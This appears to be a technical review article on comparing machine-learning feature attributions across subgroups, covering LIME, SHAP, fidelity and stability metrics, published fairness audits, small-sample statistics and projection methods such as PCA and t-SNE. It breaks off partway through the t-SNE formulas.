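# Comparing model explanations across subgroups with linked projections: methods, tools and misreadings

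## What is being compared: attributions, subgroups and projections

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it counted towards the result. A bank or hospital that runs such a method over its records gets thousands of explanations, one per case. It may then want to know whether the explanations differ between groups of people, or whether they are less reliable for some groups than for others. Researchers in data visualisation have built interactive tools for this since the second half of the 2010s. A typical tool has a scatterplot that places similar cases close together, plus charts and filters that let an analyst select a group and look at its explanations.

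### The attribution vector

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to judge loan applications. The model uses each applicant's income, debt ratio (the share of income spent repaying existing debts) and years in the current job to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. The average prediction across all applicants is 0.70. For one applicant the model predicts 0.45, and an explanation method splits the difference of −0.25 into −0.30 for debt ratio, −0.05 for income and +0.10 for years in the job.

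Those numbers, in a fixed order, are the applicant's attribution vector. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) writes it as $\phi \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of features the model uses. Ten thousand applicants give a table of ten thousand rows and $d$ columns, the same shape as the bank's original data. Subgroup comparison uses this table of attributions, usually alongside the original data.

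### What LIME, SHAP and gradient methods compute

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs each copy through the bank's model, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. The user sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user also caps the number of features in the formula, so many entries of a LIME vector can be exactly zero.

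SHAP starts from the average prediction instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a method that reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The order matters when features interact, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The entries add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, as in the loan example above. For a linear model with independent features, $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, which is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

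Gradient-based methods use the slope of the model's output: how fast the predicted probability would change if income rose slightly. A slope can be zero even though the feature mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the move from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$, walks in a straight line from there to the actual input, and accumulates the slopes along the way. Let $z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and let $\partial_i f$ be the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$. The attribution is the average slope along the line, times the distance the feature travelled:

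$$\phi_i = \left[\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_t)\, dt\right](x_i - x'_i)$$

These entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

An entry of 0.1 can be a coefficient in a local fit (LIME), a contribution of 0.1 to the predicted probability relative to the average applicant (SHAP) or to one chosen baseline (Integrated Gradients), or a rate of change per unit of the feature (plain gradients). The rate of change depends on the feature's units. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, it becomes a thousand times larger. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem, because its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ becomes a thousand times smaller. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this with a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

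The meaning of an attribution also depends on the scale of the model's output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if LIME fits its formula to a classifier's logits (the logarithm of the odds), the coefficients describe changes in logits rather than in probability. The same change in logits can produce different changes in probability. For example, adding 0.3 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 by about 7 percentage points but a probability of 0.95 by little more than 1.

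Then there is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0) it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Neither answer is an error, since each describes a different comparison. Chen and colleagues have an example closer to lending, a linear model with gender as one input and a baseline of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, a man's attribution for gender is 0; if the data code men as 1, it is −10. The model and the man are the same in both cases. By the same arithmetic a woman gets +10 under the first coding and 0 under the second, so an analyst comparing the sexes would see the whole effect sitting with one group or the other depending on a formatting decision. (Using the average applicant as the baseline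 removes the problem in this example.)

Some versions of SHAP fill in hidden features with values that are plausible given the visible ones. These versions can give credit to an input the model ignores if it correlates with one the model uses. Anyone checking whether a lending model relies on postcode, for example, needs to know which version produced the numbers. A comparison between subgroups is meaningful only if the method, baseline and output scale are the same for both.

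### Why dataset averages mislead

The usual way to summarise a table of attributions is to average each column. Suppose the bank splits its applicants into two halves of equal size and finds the following attributions, the same for everyone within a half:

| Feature | Half A | Half B | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Income | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
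| Debt ratio | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The plain mean makes years in the job look irrelevant. The mean absolute value, a common choice for SHAP summaries, corrects that but makes all the features look alike, even though one pushes predictions for the two halves in opposite directions and another affects only one half. The problem is worse for small groups. A feature with an attribution of 0.6 for 5% of applicants and 0 for the rest has a mean absolute value of 0.03 and would probably rank near the bottom. One reason *SUBPLEX* (Yuan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives for looking at subpopulations is that a feature may be important for a subgroup but not for the dataset as a whole.

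Sign reversals of this kind usually come from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call the resulting loss of information "aggregation bias". They warn that a bias a model has learned from its data can appear in local explanations but not in global ones. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of $X_1$ when $X_3$ is positive, and falls by 3 otherwise.

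In the version where the features are independent and range evenly from −1 to 1, SHAP splits the interaction between the two features, so the attribution of $X_1$ is $+1.5X_1$ in one half of the data and $-1.5X_1$ in the other. Someone with $X_1 = 0.5$ gets +0.75 in the first half and −0.75 in the second. But $X_1$ is as often negative as positive within each half, so the mean attribution is 0 in both halves, and the mean absolute value is 0.75 in both. An analyst who found exactly the right split and then compared average bars for $X_1$ would see no difference. The reversal appears only in a plot of the attributions against the values of $X_1$.

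Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, measured how much averaging can lose in a realistic case. For a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, they drew one average effect curve per feature. Together these curves reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the model's predictions. Letting some curves differ between regions of the data raised the figure to 90.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from splitting the curve for the hour of the day, because the model predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. Averaging attribution vectors causes the same problem as averaging these effect curves. Splitting does not always help, though. The software rejected a split of the curve for the year because it added nothing once the curve for the hour had been split.

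### Three separate questions about subgroups

A subgroup is any subset of the cases, whether it comes from a written condition, a selection on screen or a clustering algorithm. People who compare subgroups often run together three questions:

- Does the model treat the subgroups differently?
- Do the explanations differ between them?
- Are the explanations worse for one of them?

Checking whether the model treats groups differently requires predictions and outcomes, such as approval rates and error rates, but not necessarily attributions. Attributions can still show differences that approval rates don't. For example, the model might approve two groups of applicants at the same rate but reject one mostly for short employment and the other mostly for low income.

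Attributions can also differ between groups when the model applies the same rule to everybody, whether or not that rule is fair. Suppose the bank's model is linear and adds 0.01 to the predicted probability for every thousand dollars of income. One group earns 60 thousand on average and another, equally large, earns 40 thousand. By the SHAP formula for linear models, the average attribution of income is +0.10 in the richer group and −0.10 in the poorer one. If the analyst recomputes SHAP separately for each group, with the group's own average as the baseline, both averages become 0 by construction. A difference in attributions is therefore a reason to check the underlying data and the baseline before drawing conclusions about the model.

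Measures such as fidelity (how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour) and stability (how little it changes under small changes to the input or on a rerun) show whether an explanation method works worse for one subgroup. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports fidelity gaps of up to 7% between subgroups in experiments on four tabular datasets, so average fidelity overstates the quality of explanations for some people. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) uses the term "explanation fairness" for a gap in explanation quality between subgroups, which is easy to misread as a statement about the model's decisions. In the linear example above, SHAP describes the model exactly for both income groups, so the quality gap is zero even though the average attributions differ by 0.20. By contrast, LIME's straight-line fit may be accurate for a group where the model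 is nearly linear and inaccurate for one where it curves sharply, yet the two groups' attributions could look similar.

### Projections, linked views, brushing and query filters

Real lending models may have dozens of features rather than three, which is too many to show on a few charts. A projection places each case on a flat scatterplot so that cases with similar values across many columns tend to be close together. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP are common methods, and each preserves different aspects of the original distances. The analyst can project either of the bank's two tables. A data projection places applicants by their features, so neighbours have similar finances. An attribution projection places them by their attribution vectors, so the same features moved neighbours' scores in the same direction, though their circumstances may be quite different.

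Linked views are several charts of the same cases that share one selection. Brushing means selecting cases by drawing around their points with the mouse. If the analyst brushes a clump on the attribution projection, the attribution chart might redraw to show that debt ratio has the largest attributions for these applicants, while a histogram of years in the job highlights where they fall. A query filter selects cases by a written condition, such as `years_in_job < 2 AND debt_ratio > 0.4`, and updates the same charts.

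This way of working predates its use on attributions and is applied much more widely. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) surveys 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 and describes a recurring pattern of overview first and detail on demand. DeepVID, a tool for diagnosing image classifiers, lays out images of handwritten digits with t-SNE. The user draws a lasso around points between the clusters for 4 and 9, and the tool displays those images for closer study.

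### From single explanations to groups of them

Early work on attributions focused on reading one explanation at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of a single message showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". One message can't show how often this happens, so Ribeiro and colleagues gave the user a small, varied set of explained cases.

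Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, grouped the explanations for a whole dataset. They worked with a New York hospital on a model that used the drugs given in the emergency department to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Their algorithm removes drugs from a patient's record one at a time, always choosing the drug whose removal changes the prediction score most, until the prediction flips. The explanation is the set of removed drugs, minus any that a clean-up step finds unnecessary. Patients with the same explanation form a group.

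The analyst moves through three linked screens. The first shows the distribution of prediction scores and the counts of correct and incorrect predictions. Selecting a range of scores opens the second, a list with one row per explanation group. Each row shows the group's size, its errors and an odds ratio that compares its actual admissions with those of the other patients. The analyst can search this list for a drug or filter it, for instance to drop groups of fewer than 20 patients. Choosing a row opens the third screen, a matrix of the individual patients and their drugs.

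On the test set of 4,784 patients, the largest group was the one explained by sodium chloride, an intravenous fluid. It contained many errors, and its odds ratio showed no significant link with admission. The patient matrix showed that the group was mixed because the model predicted discharge when the fluid was the only drug and admission when it was given with others. The explanation named the feature without a sign, so it grouped patients whom the model pushed in opposite directions, much as a mean of absolute values combines positive and negative attributions.

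The groups also revealed a problem that was not visible in the accuracy figures. The team collected a larger dataset and added diagnoses, which raised the model's test AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.68 to 0.88. But nearly all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, which doctors make at about the time they decide on admission. This left the model little to predict, and the team judged the weaker, drugs-only model more useful in practice. This is a single case study whose medical experts were co-authors, so it is better evidence of what the workflow can reveal than of how well other analysts would do with it.

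Krause and colleagues could group patients by exact match because their data were binary and their explanations were short lists of drugs. Exact matching doesn't work for attribution vectors, because two loan applicants will almost never have identical values in every column. Grouping them requires a measure of similarity. SUBPLEX, Yuan and colleagues' tool for computational notebooks, computes distances between attribution vectors and uses them to cluster the cases and draw the projection. Analysts can also define their own subgroups, by brushing or by query, and compare their attributions side by side.

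## Measuring explanation quality in each subgroup

To find out whether explanations are worse for one subgroup than for another, analysts need to score the quality of each explanation. They can compute most of the common scores for a single case and then average them over a subgroup.

### Fidelity

The simplest definition of fidelity compares outputs. LIME's linear formula makes its own prediction for the applicant it explains, and the analyst checks whether this matches the prediction of the bank's model. For a subgroup $G$ with $n_G$ cases, fidelity is

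$$F_G = \frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G} L\big(f(x_i),\, g_i(x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g_i$ is the simple formula that explains case $i$, and $L$ is 1 if the two give the same decision and 0 if they don't. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues use this definition in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, along with versions based on the average error and on AUROC.

This kind of agreement doesn't depend on how an explanation divides credit between features. SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction by construction, so with all features included, SHAP gets a perfect score with any baseline. High fidelity is also easy when a model predicts the same thing for everybody. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited their law-school data to features with no measurable information about race, every model gave all students the same prediction, so the fidelity gap fell to zero but the explanations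 were trivial.

Other definitions test the explanation by changing the inputs. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, hold a case's $k$ most important features fixed, add random noise to the rest, and record how far the prediction moves:

$$P(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\big|$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy copy. A large value of this "prediction gap" is bad because it means supposedly unimportant features moved the prediction. For linear models, whose true weights are available, they also compute the share of the explanation's top $k$ features that are in the top $k$ by weight. The published formulas rank features by signed value, so a strongly negative attribution would count as unimportant. Anyone reusing them should probably take absolute values first.

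The prediction gap also depends on how steep the model is around the applicant, regardless of the explanation. The same change in logits moves a probability near 0.50 much further than one near 0.95, so a subgroup of borderline applicants can look worse explained than a subgroup of safe ones even if the explanations are equally good. One check is to repeat the calculation with $k$ random features and measure how much better the explanation does.

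Yeh and colleagues' "infidelity", which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates, treats the attributions as a forecast. The analyst changes the input by an amount $I$, uses the attributions to predict the change in the output, and compares this with the actual change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

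Suppose LIME gives two applicants the same coefficient for income, 0.01 per thousand dollars. Cutting income by 20 thousand should then lower each probability by 0.20. If the model's output falls by 0.20 for one applicant, the squared error is 0. If it falls by only 0.05 for the other, the squared error is 0.0225. The two explanations are identical but one is much less accurate. (The formula expects attributions per unit of each feature, as in LIME or plain gradients, so SHAP values need rescaling first.)

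Measures that alter inputs can create cases unlike any in the training data. For example, changing an applicant's years in the job without changing their age can produce an unrealistic applicant, and the model's output for that applicant may mean little. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that the baseline, the replacement values and the order of the changes can all affect the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes two popular scores, which insert or delete features in order of importance, as unreliable in their current state. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that the explanation method ranked highest by one fidelity measure often ranks last by another. A reported fidelity gap therefore means little unless the measure and its settings are also reported.

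### Stability, consistency and sparsity

Dai and colleagues measure three more properties of an explanation. For instability, they add noise to all the features and measure how far the attribution vector moves. For inconsistency, they leave the input alone and rerun the method with $m$ different random seeds. For complexity, the opposite of sparsity, they count the attributions above a threshold $t$:

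$$\text{instability}(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\rVert_1$$

$$\text{inconsistency}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\phi^{(0)}(x)-\phi^{(j)}(x)\rVert_1$$

$$\text{complexity}(x)=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[\phi_i(x)>t]$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If an applicant's vector is (−0.30, −0.05, +0.10) and a noisy copy's is (−0.20, −0.10, +0.10), the distance is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15.

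An explanation method can be stable and consistent without being accurate. A method that gives every applicant the same vector is perfectly stable and consistent but useless. Plain gradients involve no randomness, so their inconsistency is always zero. A sharp change in an explanation can also be correct if the applicant is close to a threshold where the model switches rules. These distances grow with the size of the attributions, so a subgroup with larger attributions will tend to look less stable. Dividing by the size of each vector corrects for this.

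Sparsity affects how easy an explanation is to read more than how accurate it is. Dai and colleagues don't consider a difference in sparsity unfair in itself, because the model may use more features for one group. In that case, forcing the explanations to be equally short could make them less faithful.

### Turning scores into a fidelity gap

Balagopalan and colleagues use two formulas. One compares the worst-explained subgroup with the average over all cases, and the other averages the absolute differences between all pairs of subgroups:

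$$\Delta_{\text{worst}}=\max_G\,(F_{\text{all}}-F_G)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{pairs}}=\text{mean over pairs } (G,H) \text{ of } |F_G-F_H|$$

With two subgroups, $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ equals $\Delta_{\text{pairs}}$ multiplied by the better-explained subgroup's share of the cases. If the worse-explained subgroup makes up 95% of the data, $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ is only a twentieth of $\Delta_{\text{pairs}}$. With many subgroups, $\Delta_{\text{pairs}}$ can be small even when one subgroup is explained badly, if the others are explained well. Both are worth reporting, along with the fidelity and size of each subgroup.

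### The two audits of 2022

Balagopalan and colleagues audited four datasets: incomes (by sex), bar-exam results of law students (by race, in five groups), deaths in intensive care (by sex) and reoffending (by race, in two groups). For each they trained a logistic regression and a neural network. They explained both with LIME, SHAP and two global methods, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per feature), each of which imitates the model across the whole dataset. LIME's gaps, in percentage points, were:

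| Dataset | Worst group, logistic regression | Worst group, neural network | Mean of pairs, logistic regression | Mean of pairs, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law school | 2.0 | 21.4 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The often-quoted figure of 21% is the worst-group gap for the neural network on the law-school data. The other headline figure, a 7% gap between race groups in MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, matches the mean gap between pairs of groups for the two global methods on the same data (7.3 and 7.4 points). The team measured larger gaps for LIME, at 12.2 points on the law-school data and 20.6 points between the sexes on the income data.

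The large gaps come from neural networks on two of the four datasets, and the minority doesn't always get the worse explanations. In the income data, the ratio of 6.9 to 20.6 implies that the better-explained sex made up about a third of the cases. Women are that third, so LIME's explanations were worse for men.

The team then tried to shrink the gaps. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the examples it had initially got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting the decision trees mostly didn't help, and in one case it made the gap substantially larger.

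To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and its explanation. They fixed average fidelity at 85% and raised the fidelity gap from 0 to 15 points. Larger gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist outside the team, told MIT News that the difference was around one percentage point. The probabilities of a correct decision came from user studies of a different task, so the simulation shows what would happen if people reacted to law-school explanations in the same way.

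Dai and colleagues compared explanation quality between groups using three datasets (German credit records, student performance and the COMPAS reoffending data), two model types and six explanation methods. They found a significant difference in 30 of 162 tests (18.5%). Prediction-gap fidelity and sparsity each differed significantly in 11 of 36 tests, stability in 5 of 36 and consistency in 1 of 36. In half of the settings with any significant difference, only one measure showed a difference.

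The tests compared five averages per group, one from each random split of the data, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.008. Chance alone would produce up to about eight significant results in 162. The results are decent evidence that some gaps exist, but not that any particular gap does.

The two audits differ on SHAP because they define fidelity differently. Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the attributions reproduce the prediction, which SHAP guarantees, so it had no gaps in their main test. Its gaps grew when they limited the number of features in the explanation, as people often do in practice. Dai and colleagues checked whether the attributions pick out the right features, which SHAP doesn't guarantee, and found significant fidelity gaps more often for SHAP than for any other method.

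### Where the gaps come from

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to test possible causes of the gaps between groups for LIME. The largest gap, 27.6 points, appeared in a neural network when the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed strongly between the groups. Leaving part of one group's range out of the training data produced gaps of up to 4.5 points. Group size mattered much less. Raising the disadvantaged group from 5% to 50% of the training data left the gap at about 0.2 points for models that didn't use group membership. However, the 5% group still had about 700 training cases, so the result may not extend to very small groups.

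Similar gaps appear in language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six attribution methods to five models, including BERT and GPT-2. Some of their data were sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words. Across 5,040 runs with seven quality measures, 72.4% showed a significant gender difference, and 54.8% had an effect size of at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

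The differences persisted when the team trained models from scratch on the balanced pairs, so skewed training data can't be the whole cause. But those models were trained to identify gender, so they had to treat the two versions in each pair differently. The differences were less common on tasks where gender mattered less.

### What a small subgroup can settle

Suppose the bank finds that LIME agrees with its model for 900 of 1,000 applicants in one subgroup and for 41 of 50 in another. Fidelity is 90% and 82%, a gap of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

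$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{50}}=\sqrt{0.00009+0.00295}\approx0.055$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±11 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +19 points, so the data don't settle whether there is one.

About 97% of the variance comes from the small subgroup's 50 cases, so explaining more applicants from the large subgroup would hardly help. If the percentages stayed the same, the small subgroup would need about 95 cases for the interval to exclude zero, and about 1,000 to narrow it to ±3 points. An interval built from Wilson scores, which suits small counts better, runs from about −0.5 to +21 points. It barely includes zero, so the conclusion is the same. Both intervals assume that the analyst chose the subgroup before seeing its scores and made only one comparison.

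For measures that aren't yes-or-no, the variance of the scores within each subgroup replaces the products in the formula. For AUROC, the analyst can resample the cases many times and recompute the gap each time.

Absolute gaps can't be negative, so they average above zero even when subgroups don't differ. If both subgroups had a true fidelity of 90%, samples of 1,000 and 50 would still show an absolute gap of about 3.5 points on average. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) compared justifications that language models wrote for pairs of people who differed only in a demographic attribute, usually signalled by a name, and tested whether absolute differences in length, tone and other properties exceeded zero. Almost any two texts differ in length, so the resulting p-values below $10^{-62}$ don't show that the demographic group was the cause. Pairs of names from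 the same group would have provided a baseline.

Balagopalan and colleagues' significance tests may have a similar problem. Neither of their gap formulas can go below zero, and five positive results in five replications are enough to pass their one-sided test. The spread between replications is more informative. A gap of 21.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4 is hard to attribute to chance, whereas a gap of 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.4 could easily be noise.

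What an interval covers also matters. Mhasawade and colleagues report a gap of 7.8 points in the income data, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 7.9. With fewer than 15,000 test cases, sampling error alone should make the interval several times wider. The reported interval probably covers only the variation between five random seeds, not the uncertainty about which people ended up in the data.

### Similar attributions, unequal quality

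A simpler approach is to check whether the attributions themselves look alike across groups. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They used 90,595 retinal photographs to train and test a network that separates healthy eyes from diseased ones, and made heat maps of the regions behind its predictions. They scaled each map to sum to 1, averaged the maps within each ethnic group to get $\mu_g$, and defined the Explanation Consistency Score as

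$$\mathrm{ECS}(g,h)=1-\mathrm{JS}(\mu_g\,\|\,\mu_h)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A score of 1 means that the average maps are identical.

The network detected 77% of diseased eyes among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. The heat maps differed much less between groups. Each group's average similarity score against the other four was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one attribution method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with another. The scores were somewhat lower, from 0.77 to 0.87, among patients with the mildest stage of the disease.

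The explanations may still have differed in quality. Djoumessi and Berens used only correctly classified images, which excludes the diseased eyes that the network missed (46% among Caucasian patients and 23% among patients of Indian origin). Averaging can also hide differences. If half of one group's maps highlight the left side of the retina and half the right, while every map in another group highlights both sides equally, the averages are identical and the score is 1. Individual maps did vary a lot here, with an average similarity to their own group's mean of only 0.43 to 0.57.

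More seriously, the score does not compare the maps with the network's behaviour. Two groups can have identical attributions that are accurate for one group and inaccurate for the other, as with the two applicants who have the same income coefficient.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a definition that allows for legitimate differences between groups. Among people with the same task-relevant features $X_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of explanations $E(X)$ should not depend on the protected attribute $A$, such as sex or race:

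$$P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=b)$$

They add five requirements. Similar people should get similar explanations, an explanation should not change when only the protected attribute does, and explanations should have the same distribution in each group. Acting on an explanation should take the same effort in each group, and each group should be equally able to understand it. According to their survey, no existing measure covers the last requirement.

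The requirement of equal distributions is debatable. The SHAP values in the earlier example of richer and poorer applicants fail it, although they satisfy the definition if income counts as task-relevant. The definition also concerns equality, not accuracy, so a method that gives everyone the same meaningless vector satisfies it.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that explanations are fair. Their proof sketch relies on a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly elsewhere. This concern is serious for an outside auditor but less serious for a bank examining its own model.

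### Explanations written by language models

Many people affected by a decision never see an attribution vector. Some organisations use language models to turn SHAP values into text, and the text can be less accurate for some groups even if the SHAP values are not. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models explained each prediction in words, based on its three largest SHAP values. The researchers then checked three things in each text: the feature values, the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance. For each of these,

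$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of correct statements}}{\text{number of features with such a statement}}$$

A text that leaves out a feature's direction loses nothing on this score, so they measured coverage separately.

To find the source of a disparity, one study had models write each explanation three times, with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one attribute swapped. If the swap changes the text, the label itself has an effect. If a gap between groups remains when the attributes are hidden, the gap comes from other features.

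After correction for multiple tests, 19 disparities in accuracy remained, none of them in the two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The cause was work experience. One to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. This affected women more because 53% of them had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. Hiding sex from the language model would not fix an error like this.

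Differences in coverage mostly came from the race label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. This appeared in 38% of explanations for non-white law-school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the 38% to 10%. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers displaced other content. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was in the prompt and 28.0% when it was not.

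Only the two most accurate models with the protected attributes withheld showed no significant disparity between groups. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone undetected. The accuracy scores also measure the text's agreement with the SHAP values, not with the model, so a text can score 100% while repeating a poor explanation.

### Quality scores in a linked view

To use these scores in a linked view, the analyst adds them to the table of cases as extra columns. The analyst can then colour each applicant in a scatterplot by instability, or use a filter such as `agrees = 0 AND years_in_job < 2` to select recent hires for whom LIME and the model disagree. This only works for measures defined for a single case.

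| Measure | Exists for | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's decision | Each case | Two colours, or a filter |
| Prediction gap, infidelity | Each case | Colour scale, or a threshold |
| Instability, inconsistency | Each case | Colour scale, or a threshold |
| Complexity | Each case | Colour scale, or a histogram |
| AUROC fidelity | A group | Number, updated with each selection |
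| Fidelity gap | Two or more groups | Number with its interval |
| Explanation Consistency Score | A pair of groups | Number, beside the two average maps |

AUROC fidelity measures how often the explanation's score ranks a case that the model labels positive above one that it labels negative. It requires cases of both kinds, so it is undefined if the analyst selects only approved applicants.

The Faithfulness Estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses, runs from −1 to 1, so a colour scale that is neutral at zero suits it. Instability has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can make all the others look the same unless the analyst caps the scale. Analysts can also compare the share of each subgroup whose explanation quality is above a threshold. Popoola and Sheppard describe this measure alongside the difference in mean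 quality. The two measures can give different results, for example when one subgroup has uniformly mediocre explanations and another has a mix of excellent and very poor ones.

Colour can also mislead about rates. In the bank's example, colouring the disagreements red puts 100 red points in the large subgroup and 9 in the small one, although the small subgroup has the higher disagreement rate (18% against 10%). The display should therefore show the rate, the number of cases and the interval for the analyst's selection.

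The scores take a lot of computation, so it is better to compute the columns before the session. Dai and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per case for the prediction gap, which would mean 10 million model predictions for 10,000 applicants. They used only five copies for instability, because each one requires a new explanation. Averaging over hundreds of cases smooths out the noise from using so few copies, but a single point may change colour if the analyst repeats the calculation.

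## Choosing what to project and with which method

Colouring a scatterplot by explanation quality shows where the badly explained cases are, but their positions depend on which of the bank's two tables (features or attributions) the analyst projects, and on the method and settings. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work on either table. In the formulas below, $r_i$ is the row for case $i$ in the chosen table, and $y_i$ is that case's position on the plot.

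### PCA

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the flat view of the data that shows the most variation. It subtracts the average row $\bar r$ from every row and computes the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(r_i-\bar r)^\top$$

The first component is the direction $u_1$ along which the cases vary most, meaning the vector of length 1 that makes $u^\top C u$ as large as possible. The second component, $u_2$, is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to $u_1$. The coordinates of a case on the plot are $u_1^\top(r_i-\bar r)$ and $u_2^\top(r_i-\bar r)$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along all the components, from largest to smallest, the plot shows this share of the total:

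$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

In the earlier bank example, everyone in half A had attributions of (+0.3, +0.3, −0.6) for years in the job, income and debt ratio, and everyone in half B had (−0.3, +0.3, 0). The average is (0, +0.3, −0.3), so the halves differ from it by (+0.3, 0, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0, +0.3). All the variation lies along one line, so the first component accounts for 100% of it. Income doesn't contribute to this component because its attribution is the same for everyone.

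Two cases are never further apart on a PCA plot than in the table, because PCA only discards differences. Applicants who overlap on the plot may differ a lot on components the plot leaves out. This matters for small subgroups. A feature with an attribution of 0.6 for 5% of applicants and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.017, less than a fifth of the variance of years in the job in the example above (0.09). The first two components could easily leave out the direction that sets the 5% apart.

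### t-SNE

PCA is good at keeping dissimilar cases apart. The method of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, puts more weight on keeping similar cases together. It starts by turning the distances from each case to all the others into affinities that sum to 1:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert r_i-r_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

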